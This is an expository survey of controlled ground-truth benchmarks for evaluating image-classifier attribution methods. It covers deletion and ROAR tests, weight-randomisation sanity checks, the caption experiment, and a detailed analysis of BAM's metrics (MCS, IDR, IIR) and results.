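# Controlled ground-truth benchmarks for validating attribution methods

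## How can anyone tell whether an attribution map is right?

An attribution method scores each part of an input by its importance to a machine-learning model's output. Researchers have used these methods mostly on neural networks that classify images. Such a network takes the pixel values of a photograph, passes them through many layers of arithmetic whose constants (the weights) come from training, and returns one number for each class it has learned, such as "zebra" or "cab". Because these numbers don't show which pixels mattered, an attribution method produces a saliency map, an image of the same size as the photograph in which each pixel shows its score.

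Different attribution methods often produce different maps for the same network and photograph. Choosing between them is hard because nobody has the true map. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone who knew what was important to the model wouldn't need to estimate it. Controlled ground-truth benchmarks are an attempt to get round this problem. Researchers build the images, the labels or the model themselves, so that they know some facts about importance beforehand, and then check whether the maps agree with those facts.

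### What the methods compute

The simplest map is the gradient. For each pixel it gives the rate at which the class score would change if the pixel's value changed very slightly. Gradient maps tend to look noisy, and SmoothGrad cleans them up by adding random noise to many copies of the image and averaging the resulting maps. The gradient also suffers from saturation: once a feature is clearly present, a little more of it may leave the score where it was, so the gradient is close to zero although the model depends on the feature. Gradient × Input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value, is one response to this. Integrated Gradients is another. It starts from a baseline image $b$ that stands for the absence of any feature (often an all-black image), moves in small steps to the real image $x$, and adds up the gradients of the class score $S$ along the way. Adebayo,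 Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give a definition under which the score of pixel $i$ is its difference from the baseline, multiplied by its average gradient on that path:

$$\mathrm{score}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i S\big(b + t\,(x-b)\big)\,dt .$$

The scores of all the pixels then sum to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline.

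Guided Backpropagation changes how the gradient travels back through the network. Many layers contain units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero. Guided Backpropagation also sets negative gradient values to zero at each of these units, which usually produces a crisp outline of the object. Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early, at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a coarse grid of pattern detectors, so its map is a soft blob over a region. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two maps together.

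LIME and SHAP need no access to the network's internals. For images, both divide the picture into superpixels (patches of neighbouring, similar pixels), hide some of them, and record how the output changes. LIME fits a simple linear model to those records and uses its coefficients as the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which scores each patch by its average contribution across the possible combinations of patches.

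*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which scores a concept for a whole class of images, while the other methods score pixels in one image. To find out whether stripes matter for "zebra", a user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activity of one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary is the vector for "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which a small step in that direction raises the zebra score. Any random set of pictures also yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard a concept if its score does not differ reliably from 0.5.

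A gradient measures how the model's output responds to a tiny change in a pixel, while a Shapley value measures the effect of a patch being present or absent. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that each method describes some mathematical property of the model, and that treating that property as "importance" needs its own justification.

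### Why a sensible-looking map can mislead

A map that highlights the bird when a model answers "bird" may look right and still be wrong, because the model may have used different evidence from the evidence a person would use. Zhou and colleagues imagine a network that learns to detect cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a specialist cancer centre. The cancer centre prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images, and cancer is far more common in those images, so the network may learn to rely on the timestamp. If it does, a map that highlights the tumour would be wrong about the network, even if it looked right to a doctor.

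Researchers call a map plausible when it matches human expectations and faithful when it matches the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, makes the same distinction between what the model does and what a human would do with the same input. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, had already warned that a map need not fall on the object, since the surroundings, or something missing from the picture, can be decisive. In their example, part of the evidence that a handwritten digit is a 3 is the blank space on the left, where an 8 would have a stroke. A map that covers only the inked digit leaves out that evidence.

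Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a fixed formula that marks where the brightness of an image changes, without using any network. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) also concludes, from a mathematical analysis, that Guided Backpropagation largely recovers parts of the input image, whatever the network's decision. This is partly why its maps are easy for people to read.

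"Right" also has two meanings here, and confusing them causes problems throughout this literature. Model ground truth is what the trained model depends on, whether or not this is sensible. Data ground truth is which features carry information about the label in the process that generated the data. In the X-ray example, the tumour and the timestamp both belong to the data ground truth, but a particular network may use only one of them. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, add the opposite case, where an overfitted model relies on features with no general connection to the label. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, take model ground truth as the target of most evaluation work, and it is the natural target for anyone who wants to know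 what a network is doing. However, benchmark builders usually control the data, so they have to argue from the data to what the model depends on.

### Deleting the pixels that score highest

Before anyone built benchmarks with known ground truth, researchers looked for tests that would work on any network. Samek and colleagues replaced the 9 × 9 pixel patch that the map scored highest with random values, then the next highest, up to 100 patches or 15.7% of the image, and recorded the class score after each step. A good map should find the pixels whose loss makes the class score fall fastest. The researchers averaged the fall over the steps and images to get a single number for each method. Insertion instead starts with a blank image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first.

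The weakness is that a photograph full of random or grey patches is unlike anything in the training data. A network's output on such an input, which researchers call out of distribution, may be erratic. The score may therefore fall because the important pixels are gone, or because the image is out of distribution. Hooker and colleagues measured how large the second effect can be. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the damaged images still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

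The result also depends on choices unrelated to the map. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a comparison in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the value used to replace deleted pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists patch size and the choice of class as further sources of variation. The test can also fail logically, whatever the replacement value. Zhou and colleagues consider a model that outputs yes if either of two features is present. When both are present, deleting one doesn't change the output, so the test scores that feature as useless.

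### Remove and Retrain

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed Remove and Retrain (ROAR). This test computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-scoring share of pixels in each image with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the modified images. Because the new network was trained on images with grey patches, the patches alone should not confuse it. If its accuracy still drops sharply, the deleted pixels carried information that the rest of the image could not replace. The researchers trained five networks on each of 540 modified datasets. Gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, two variants that combine many noisy maps, did much better.

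Hooker and colleagues admit that, after retraining, the network being tested is no longer the one that the maps explain. Suppose that a model relies only on feature A, but feature B would work just as well. A correct map highlights A, the test deletes A, the new network learns B, and accuracy does not drop. Zhou and colleagues use this case to show that the test can reject a correct explanation. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that Remove and Retrain measures how informative the pixels are in the data, and they left it out of their comparison of methods that explain models.

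A small demonstration by Hooker and colleagues supports that criticism, perhaps unintentionally. They generated data with 16 features, of which only four depended on the label, and fitted a linear model. They then deleted features in what they considered the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Accuracy fell early when they didn't retrain the model, which made the bad ranking look good, but with retraining it held until they began deleting the informative features. However, all 16 features in their data share a common noise term, so a linear model can improve its predictions by using the other twelve to subtract the noise (such features are known as suppressor variables). If the model did this, the early fall correctly reflected its use of those twelve features, while the retrained result correctly reflected which features in the data were informative.

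Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring a finished attribution map usually improves its score on this test. They used a standard filter with no access to the network or the image. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, such a step cannot add information about the network to the map. Yet blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, covering three datasets and nine kinds of map. Deleting pixels in a compact block seems to do more damage than deleting scattered ones. On a set of bird photographs, deleting half of each image as one random rectangle cut the retrained accuracy to 28%, while deleting half of the pixels at random left it at 71%. Neither deletion used any knowledge of the model, so a method can score well on this test because its maps highlight compact regions.

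### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues changed the model and kept the image the same. A network's weights hold what it has learned, so if they are replaced with random numbers, a map that explained the trained network should look quite different. They randomised the layers one after another from the output down to the input, and compared each new map with the original. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same however many layers were randomised. In Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input maps, the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the picture remained visible, so a person could easily miss the difference. In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels and again checked whether the maps changed.

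A method that fails the weight-randomization test badly is hard to defend for debugging, but passing is only weak evidence that a method is correct. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls sensitivity to the weights a necessary but not a sufficient condition for a correct explanation. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that a method that outputs random noise gets an almost perfect score under one common measure of similarity between maps. The measure depends on how far two maps vary together, and two maps of pure noise do not vary together at all.

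Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes change only a little when the upper layers of a network are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change to the layers above can make the network respond to it, so a good map leaves the lake dark before and after. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation test badly, clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. The two findings may be compatible. A map that merely traces edges could still highlight pixels that most image classifiers need, and it would then do well in the deletion test while showing very little about the particular network. Neither test can settle whether this happens, because neither includes a case with a known right answer.

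### Captions written on photographs

Kim and colleagues built such a case to test TCAV. They used photographs of three classes, zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and wrote a caption at the bottom of each photograph. The caption is a planted feature, a pattern that the experimenter adds to the data to control how it relates to the label. The noise level, between 0 and 1, is the probability that a random word replaces the correct caption. At 0, every picture of a cab is captioned "cab". At 0.3, each picture has a 30% chance of getting a random word such as "rabbit". At 1, the captions are unrelated to the class.

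Four networks, each trained at a different level of caption noise, could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. Testing each network on photographs without captions showed which it used, because accuracy would stay high if the network had been using the picture and fall if it had needed the caption. For cabs, accuracy stayed high at every noise level, even when the training captions were always correct. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions got noisier. TCAV scores for the concepts "picture" and "caption" followed the same pattern.

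They then asked people to judge from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network. Fifty workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk each saw maps for either the network with perfect captions or the one with worthless captions, made with Integrated Gradients and with SmoothGrad. In each of six tasks, a worker looked at four photographs with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption to the network on ten-point scales, and rated their own confidence. Workers correctly identified which was more important 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In more than half of the conditions, they saw no significant difference or picked the wrong one. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

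Kim and colleagues speak of an "approximated" ground truth, with good reason. High accuracy without captions proves that the network could manage with the picture alone, but the caption may still have influenced it when present. This doubt applies to the network trained on perfect captions, but hardly to the one trained on worthless captions, since using them would not have improved its accuracy. The second network therefore provides stronger evidence, and there too the workers could not tell from the cab maps that the picture mattered more. Printed letters consist almost entirely of sharp edges, which may be why they stood out.

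The study measured maps and readers together, so the 52% could come from wrong scores or from people misreading correct ones. It also tested only three classes and two kinds of map, too few to rank attribution methods in general. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) name the caption experiment as the closest forerunner of their benchmark, BAM, which scores maps numerically without human readers.

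## How does BAM make a feature's relative importance known?

Suppose someone pastes the same grey square into every training image, whatever its class. The square can't help a network tell the classes apart, so it should matter less to the network than the piece of photograph underneath it. Yang and Kim of Google Brain apply the same reasoning to a dog pasted into every training image. If a saliency map scores the dog above the pixels it hides, the map contains a false positive, meaning high attribution for a feature that matters little or not at all. A highlighted dog is more dangerous than a highlighted square because people will readily believe that the network was looking for dogs.

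An experimenter can make the dog matter more to one network than to another by controlling how often it appears and in which classes. The experimenter then knows the dog's relative importance, even though nobody knows exactly how important it is to either network. Yang and Kim therefore compare networks instead of requiring a score of zero for the dog, because the dog may still have some small effect and a useless method that gave every pixel zero would pass perfectly. Comparing two networks also avoids a problem of scale, since a score of 0.3 may be high for one attribution method and low for another.

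*BIM* (Yang and Kim, 2019), the first version of the paper, claimed more than the revision. It described models with known "ground truth" and concluded that an object present in every class provides no evidence for the prediction at all. The November 2019 revision changed the name to BAM and limited the claim to comparisons. Later work interprets the benchmark in different ways. *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation* (2021), which tests its own method on BAM images, counts a method as reasonable only if it highlights the object for a network trained on object labels and the scene for one trained on scene labels. *XAI-Units* (2025), a toolkit for testing attribution methods, lists BAM as having no ground truth available. Both descriptions are incomplete, because the revised benchmark establishes which of two importances is greater but not how large either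 is.

### Pasting objects into scenes

Yang and Kim took the objects from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined each object so that it can be cut out. They took the scenes from MiniPlaces, a collection of photographs sorted by type of place. They used ten object classes, including backpack, bird and dog, and ten scene classes, including bamboo forest, bedroom and corn field. They rescaled each object to between a third and a half of the size of the scene and pasted it at a random position. Every object class appears in every scene class 1,000 times, for a total of 100,000 images. They filtered out scenes that already contained an object from one of the ten classes, because a bedroom with a real dog in it would still contain a dog after they removed the pasted one.

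Each image has an object label, such as "dog", and a scene label, such as "bedroom". Two networks, an object classifier and a scene classifier, each learned one of these labels from the same images. Every object is equally common in every scene, so knowing one label doesn't help predict the other.

Both networks are ResNet-50s, a standard convolutional design with 50 layers. Yang and Kim started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, then trained all the layers on 90% of the BAM images and kept the rest for testing. ImageNet has many classes of dog, so the scene classifier probably started out able to detect dogs, although this ability doesn't help with its new task.

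The cut-outs may be less clean than the description suggests. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) builds a larger version, eBAM, from all 80 object classes of MSCOCO and 100 scene classes of MiniPlaces. A large number of the extracted objects were tiny, unrecognisable patches, so eBAM includes only objects that a detector labelled correctly with more than 50% confidence. If BAM's ten object classes contain similar patches, they would explain some of the object classifier's mistakes.

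### Taking away the object or the scene

Yang and Kim tested both networks on images with either the scene or the object removed, to check which part each network needed. They removed the scene by filling the background with grey, and removed the object by using the original photograph of the scene. With ten classes, random guessing is about 10% accurate.

| Test images | Accuracy of the object classifier | Accuracy of the scene classifier |
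|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

The two low figures follow from how Yang and Kim built the dataset. A bare bedroom carries no information about which object they had pasted into it, so a classifier could name the object only by luck. These figures therefore confirm that the dataset is balanced, and would have been much the same for any network. Because the rest of the picture could not have helped, the object classifier's 91.1% must come from the object, which is therefore certainly important to this network.

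The scene classifier might have come to depend on the pasted object indirectly, for instance by relying on there being one in every picture, but its high accuracy on bare scenes shows that it hadn't. Neither network was trained on grey backgrounds or bare scenes, so these images are out of distribution. If accuracy had fallen, the unfamiliar images could have been the cause, as in the deletion tests, but they can hardly explain accuracy that stays high. The figures for the two networks show that on average the object matters much more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier. *Best of both worlds* (2021) also reports that its BAM object classifier does not rely on the scene and that its scene classifier does not rely on the pasted object.

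The first version of the paper reports two further checks. Removing the object left 98.3% of the scene classifier's correct predictions still correct, and removing the scene did the same for 98.4% of the object classifier's. Yang and Kim also compared each network's output probabilities before and after the removal using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. For the scene classifier, the median divergence was about 0.00000008 where the prediction stayed the same and 1.0 where it changed.

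Such a tiny divergence doesn't quite prove that the object had no effect. When a network is almost certain of its answer, its raw class scores can change considerably while its probabilities stay nearly the same, and the gradient maps in BAM explain the raw scores.

### Making the dog more or less common

Comparing two networks with different labels gives only one large contrast. For finer comparisons, Yang and Kim varied how many classes contain the dog. They call an object that appears in every image of one or more classes a common feature. Its commonality, $k$, is the share of classes in which it appears. At $k = 0.1$, the dog appears in every bamboo forest image and in no other scene. At $k = 0.3$, it also appears in every bedroom and corn field image, and at $k = 1$, it appears in every image. They made ten such datasets of 10,000 images each and trained one scene classifier per dataset.

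The dog should matter less to a network as $k$ rises, because it says less about the scene. With ten classes of equal size, seeing a dog narrows the choice to $10k$ classes. In the units of information theory, this is worth

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{k}\ \text{bits},$$

which comes to 3.3 bits at $k = 0.1$, 1 bit at $k = 0.5$, 0.15 bits at $k = 0.9$ and nothing at $k = 1$.

To test whether the networks followed this pattern, Yang and Kim removed the dog from the test images of bamboo forests, a class they chose at random from the ten, and measured how many images each network still recognised. The table gives the results for nine of the ten networks. The remaining network, at $k = 0.3$, lost 15 points of accuracy.

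| Commonality $k$ | Accuracy with dog | Accuracy without dog | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 78% | 19 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 77% | 21 |
| 0.4 | 95% | 75% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 78% | 18 |
| 0.6 | 95% | 81% | 14 |
| 0.7 | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 0.8 | 93% | 93% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 1.0 | 95% | 93% | 2 |

The drop generally decreases as $k$ increases, as Yang and Kim say, but almost all of the decrease happens between $k = 0.6$ and $k = 0.7$. Up to $k = 0.6$ the networks lose between 14 and 21 points, about 18 on average, and from $k = 0.7$ onward the average loss is zero.

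The differences among the first six networks may well be due to chance. Each dataset has 1,000 bamboo forest images, of which about 100 are test images, so one percentage point is about one image. A drop of 19 points measured on 100 images has a standard error of roughly 4 points, and the difference between two such drops has a standard error of 5 or 6 points. The largest and smallest of the six drops differ by only 7 points.

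So the series is closer to two levels of importance than to a graded scale. This limits what it can show about attribution methods, because Yang and Kim correlate the methods' scores with these drops. A score with one value for the first six networks and another for the last four would correlate with the drops at 0.97, while a score linear in $k$ would reach only 0.87. A high correlation therefore shows that a method can separate networks that need the dog from networks that don't, but it is weak evidence that the method can detect finer differences.

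The drops don't follow the number of bits, possibly because removing the dog also adds evidence against bamboo forest. At every $k$ below 1, all the bamboo forests in training had a dog and some other scenes had none, so a picture without a dog is more likely to be another scene. This could explain why the drop is as large at $k = 0.4$ as at $k = 0.1$.

That can't be the whole explanation, though. At $k = 0.9$ only one class had no dogs, and a network that relied heavily on the dog would have put most of the dogless bamboo forests in that class. The actual network still recognised 93% of those forests. It seems to have made little use of the dog, even though the dog carried some information about the label. The data ground truth and the model ground truth therefore differ in this case. An experimenter who had set $k$ to 0.9 and skipped the accuracy check would have expected attribution methods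 to find the dog, which the network hardly used.

These results come from one class and one network at each value of $k$, so the step might fall elsewhere with another class or a second round of training. Bamboo forests look quite unlike bedrooms, and a network could depend more on the dog in a class that is harder to recognise. The table also omits the reverse test, which pastes a dog into a type of scene that had no dogs in training. If the $k = 0.1$ network then classified a bedroom as a bamboo forest, that would be direct evidence that the dog can change its classification.

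### From averages to single images

These checks average over many images, while a saliency map explains one. When the object was removed, 98.3% of the scene classifier's correct answers stayed correct and 1.7% became wrong. That 1.7% is about 160 of the 10,000 test images. The object did matter to the answer in those images, so a saliency map that highlights it there may be right.

One of BAM's metrics depends on a stronger claim about individual images, that the object matters less to the scene classifier than the pixels it covers. Yang and Kim support this by reporting that accuracy rises from 94.0% to 95.5% when they remove the object and restore the pixels it covered. They also report that the network became more confident in 86.7% of the images it classified correctly, and that its confidence stayed roughly the same in the rest. But their table lists 86.7% for the object classifier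 and 79.5% for the scene classifier. The first version of the paper also had 93.6% in place of 95.5%, which would make the change a slight fall. All of these figures indicate that the scene classifier can do without the object, but they support the claim about covered pixels much less strongly.

Even on the more favourable figure, about 13% of the images show no clear gain in confidence. If the dog covers blank bedroom wall, perhaps neither the dog nor the wall matters to the network, so there is no correct order for a method to find. A gain in confidence is also ambiguous, because the covered pixels may have supported the right answer or the dog may have counted against it. In the second case, the dog did influence the network. Yang and Kim use only positive attributions in their metrics, so their comparison leaves out negative influence of this kind.

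### The released code and models

The *BAM* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, describes code that downloads the two photograph collections, builds the images and computes the metrics. The release also includes thirteen trained networks: the object classifier, the scene classifier, one network trained on scenes without objects, and the ten from the commonality series. Masks mark the object's pixels in the test images. For comparing networks across the commonality series, the release supplies 200 pictures of dogs in bedrooms, but the accuracy table covers bamboo forests, so it would be wise to repeat the accuracy check on bedrooms before using these pictures.

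The package appears to be unmaintained. Its only release, version 0.1, includes a prebuilt file for Python 2, which lost official support in January 2020. The page carries a notice that this is not an officially supported Google product. Google's open-source *BIM* package, the same project under its earlier name, received its last upload on 23 July 2019.

Other researchers have still used the images. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) records their use in fair representation learning, which aims to keep unwanted information out of what a network learns. *XAI-Units* marks BAM as not extensible, but eBAM shows that other researchers can repeat the construction with more classes, as long as they check the cut-outs.

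## What do BAM's three metrics measure, and how did the methods score?

A pasted object covers many pixels, so Yang and Kim average a map's scores over the object's region. Let $e_i(f,x)$ be the score of pixel $i$ in the map for network $f$ and image $x$, and let $m_i$ be 1 for pixels inside region $c$ and 0 for all others. The region's average attribution is then

$$g_c(f,x)=\frac{\sum_i m_i\,e_i(f,x)}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

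BAM prepares the maps beforehand by dropping negative scores, capping scores at the 99th percentile, and rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1. $G_c(f)$ is the average of $g_c$ over all the images that the network classified correctly. BAM leaves out misclassified images so that the network's mistakes don't count against the attribution method.

### Model contrast score

The model contrast score (MCS) compares two networks on the same kind of image:

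$$\mathrm{MCS}=G_c(f_1)-G_c(f_2),$$

where $f_1$ is the network to which the region matters more. In the main test, $f_1$ is the object classifier, $f_2$ is the scene classifier, and the averages cover 10,000 images. As an invented example, suppose that a method gives the object's region an average of 0.55 for the object classifier and 0.30 for the scene classifier. Its MCS is 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25. A positive MCS means that, on average, the method put the two networks in the right order.

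Yang and Kim also compute the contrast for a series of networks that differ in commonality, $k$. They use each of these networks in turn as $f_1$, and $f_2$ is always the network trained with a dog in every image. The contrast should shrink as the dog becomes more common in $f_1$'s training images. TCAV produces no map, so they subtract one network's TCAV score from the other's.

### Input dependence rate

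The input dependence rate (IDR) uses only the scene classifier and compares two images, a scene with a pasted object and the same scene without it. The object should matter less to this network than the scenery it covers, so the region's average should be lower when the object is there. IDR is the share of the $N$ correctly classified pairs for which this is true:

$$\mathrm{IDR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\,g_c(f,x_j^{\text{object}})<g_c(f,x_j^{\text{scene}})\,\big].$$

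The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Here are five invented pairs:

| Pair | Region's average with the object | Region's average without it | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 | yes |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.28 | no |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.12 | yes |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | yes |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.46 | no |

Three of the five pairs pass, so IDR is 60%. Yang and Kim treat the other 40% as the false positive rate. Pair 5 fails by only 0.01, too little to notice in the picture, but it counts as much as pair 2.

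### Input independence rate

For the input independence rate (IIR), Yang and Kim add a dog that is plainly visible but hardly changes the network's output. They use a network trained on scenes without objects, although the test would work on any network that allows them to compute gradients. They paste a dog into a scene and then adjust its pixels by gradient descent, in many small steps, to make the following quantity as small as possible:

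$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2-\eta_1\|\delta\|_2+R.$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the scene's pixels, $f(x)$ is the list of the network's raw scores for all classes, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squares. The first term is small when the class scores barely change. The second term, with weight $\eta_1=0.01$, favours larger pixel changes, because otherwise the best solution would be to add nothing. $R$ penalises colours outside the valid range and changes outside the dog's region. Yang and Kim also keep the pixels close to those of the original dog, so that the result still looks like a dog.

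In their example, the class scores moved by 0.2, while the vector of scores had a length of 31.9, so the dog changed the output by less than 1%. They report that they could find such a dog for any given input. This is not very surprising, because the network turns tens of thousands of pixel values into ten class scores, so many changes to the pixels leave the scores almost the same.

A map should then give the region about the same score with and without the dog. IIR is the share of correctly classified images for which the score changes by less than a threshold $t$, which Yang and Kim set to 10%:

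$$\mathrm{IIR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\frac{|g_c(f,x_j+\delta_j)-g_c(f,x_j)|}{g_c(f,x_j)}<t\right].$$

In another invented example, if a region's score rises from 0.40 to 0.43, the change is 7.5% and the image passes. If the score rises to 0.46, the change is 15% and the image fails.

Unlike IDR, IIR doesn't require the dog's score to be low. Yang and Kim explain in an appendix that a network trained with an object in every image learns to be insensitive to that object, so the object's score should be small. The tuned dog is added after training, when the network's sensitivities are already fixed, and it only has to leave the output unchanged. If the bamboo behind it had a high score, a high score for the dog may also be correct.

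*Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022), a scheme for documenting attribution methods, states the general principle behind IIR, which is that if a change to the input does not change the output, a method should not assign additional importance to the changed features. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* treats IIR as an extension of stability tests, which add slight noise to an image and check that the map barely changes. The tuned dog is a much harder test because it changes the image far more than slight noise does.

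### Four useless maps

Each metric on its own can give a good score to a worthless method. The table shows the scores four such methods would get. The first gives every pixel 0.5, the second gives every pixel a new random number between 0 and 1, the third is an edge detector, and the fourth gives zero to any pasted object and 0.5 to everything else.

| Map | MCS | IDR | IIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same score everywhere | 0 | 0% | 100% |
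| Random noise | about 0 | about 50% | nearly 100% |
| Edge detector | about 0 | depends on the pictures | depends on the pictures |
| Zero on every pasted object | 0 | 100% | 0% |

A uniform map gets an IDR of zero because the region's score must be strictly lower with the object than without it, and a uniform map gives equal scores. Noise almost never fails IIR because the metric averages over the object's pixels. If the dog covers 1,600 pixels, the average of 1,600 random numbers is almost always within about 0.02 of 0.5, so two such averages practically never differ by the 0.05 needed to fail.

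None of the four maps uses the network, and only MCS reveals this for all four, because it's the only metric that compares two networks. (The edge detector's MCS may differ slightly from zero because the two classifiers get slightly different images right.) But a good MCS doesn't guarantee that a method avoids false positives. A method that gives the object 0.9 for the object classifier and 0.5 for the scene classifier has an MCS of 0.4, yet it still highlights the object for a network that doesn't need it. MCS is also an average over thousands of images, so it can be good even if the order was wrong for many of them.

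The importance of each metric depends partly on how the maps are used. Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people, eight of whom had worked with saliency maps, and found that their priorities often conflicted. One researcher compared maps from different stages of a network's training and needed them to reflect changes in the network, which is close to what MCS measures. Another worked only with data like the training data and didn't care how the maps responded to altered inputs, so a poor IIR would hardly matter to that researcher.

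### Results on BAM

TCAV had the highest MCS between the object and scene classifiers, followed by Grad-CAM and then SmoothGrad, which scored higher than the plain gradient that it averages. Yang and Kim also varied the size and position of the objects and found MCS robust to both.

In the commonality series, TCAV's contrasts correlated most strongly with the accuracy drops, followed closely by Grad-CAM's. The contrasts of all the other methods changed much less. Guided Backpropagation changed very little, and the dog's edges remained visible in its maps at every level of commonality, which fits its failure in the weight-randomisation test.

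TCAV's lead needs some caution because its task was easier than that of the saliency maps. Yang and Kim gave it 100 pictures with a pasted dog and 100 without, and it only had to measure whether the dog mattered, not locate the important pixels. The scales also differ, since a concept with no influence should have a TCAV score of about 0.5, while an unimportant region of a saliency map should be near 0. The first version of the paper also reports a TCAV baseline of −0.3, computed with random concepts in place of the object. Random concepts should produce no contrast between the networks, so a value that far from zero suggests considerable noise in the measurement.

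On IDR, where a random choice of region scores about 50%, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best. Yang and Kim point out that the gradient requires the least computation of the methods they tested, and that many of the others compute it as a first step. TCAV can't be tested on IDR or IIR because it doesn't explain single images.

In the IIR test, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient scored the region much higher with the tuned dog than without it in over 80% of the images. The maps from Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM clearly highlighted the dog. Yang and Kim suspect that methods that multiply by the pixel values, such as Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, highlight the dog simply because it is visible, and they question the common practice of multiplying this way.

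The IDR and IIR measurements were repeated in ten trials of 100 image pairs each. The trials show how much the scores depend on the choice of images, but not how much they would change with newly trained networks. The IIR images may also vary little, since the test set on the PyPI page consists of 100 images of bamboo forests, each with and without a tuned dog.

### The size of a contrast depends on the method's scale

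The sign of MCS shows whether a method got the order right, but its size depends on the scale of the method's scores. If one method's scores were all half as large as another's, its MCS would be half as large too, even though both methods would distinguish the networks equally well. Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 doesn't solve this, because one map may have a few bright pixels on a dark background while another is bright over half its area.

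*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* makes this objection and supports it with results from eBAM, its enlarged version of BAM. After filtering, eBAM has 53 object classes, 100 scene classes and about 2.6 million training images. The table gives the results for ResNet-50. The ratio column is the object classifier's average divided by the scene classifier's. CEBP, or Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation, passes a class's score back to an intermediate layer through positive weights only, then subtracts the result of doing the same for the other classes.

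| Method | Object's score, object classifier | Object's score, scene classifier | MCS | Ratio | MCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.090 | 0.019 | 0.071 | 4.7 | 0.310 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 1.9 | 0.301 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.076 | 0.029 | 0.046 | 2.6 | 0.285 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.754 | 0.261 | 0.492 | 2.9 | 0.205 |
| CEBP | 0.293 | 0.025 | 0.268 | 11.7 | 0.653 |

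Grad-CAM has by far the highest MCS. But it assigns the object an attribution of 0.261 for the scene classifier, which barely depends on the object. That is almost three times what the gradient assigns the object for the object classifier, which does depend on it. By the ratio of the object's attribution for the object classifier to its attribution for the scene classifier, Grad-CAM ranks below the gradient and well below CEBP.

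The last column shows the model contrast ratio (MCR), which *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* proposes as a remedy. MCR is the share of a map's total score that lies on the object for the object classifier, minus the same share for the scene classifier. (The printed formula names the object classifier twice, which would always give zero, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.) Grad-CAM comes last on MCR. Its map for this network has only 7 × 7 cells, so the bright area spills over the edges of the object. With another network, VGG16, the map has 14 × 14 cells and Grad-CAM comes second.

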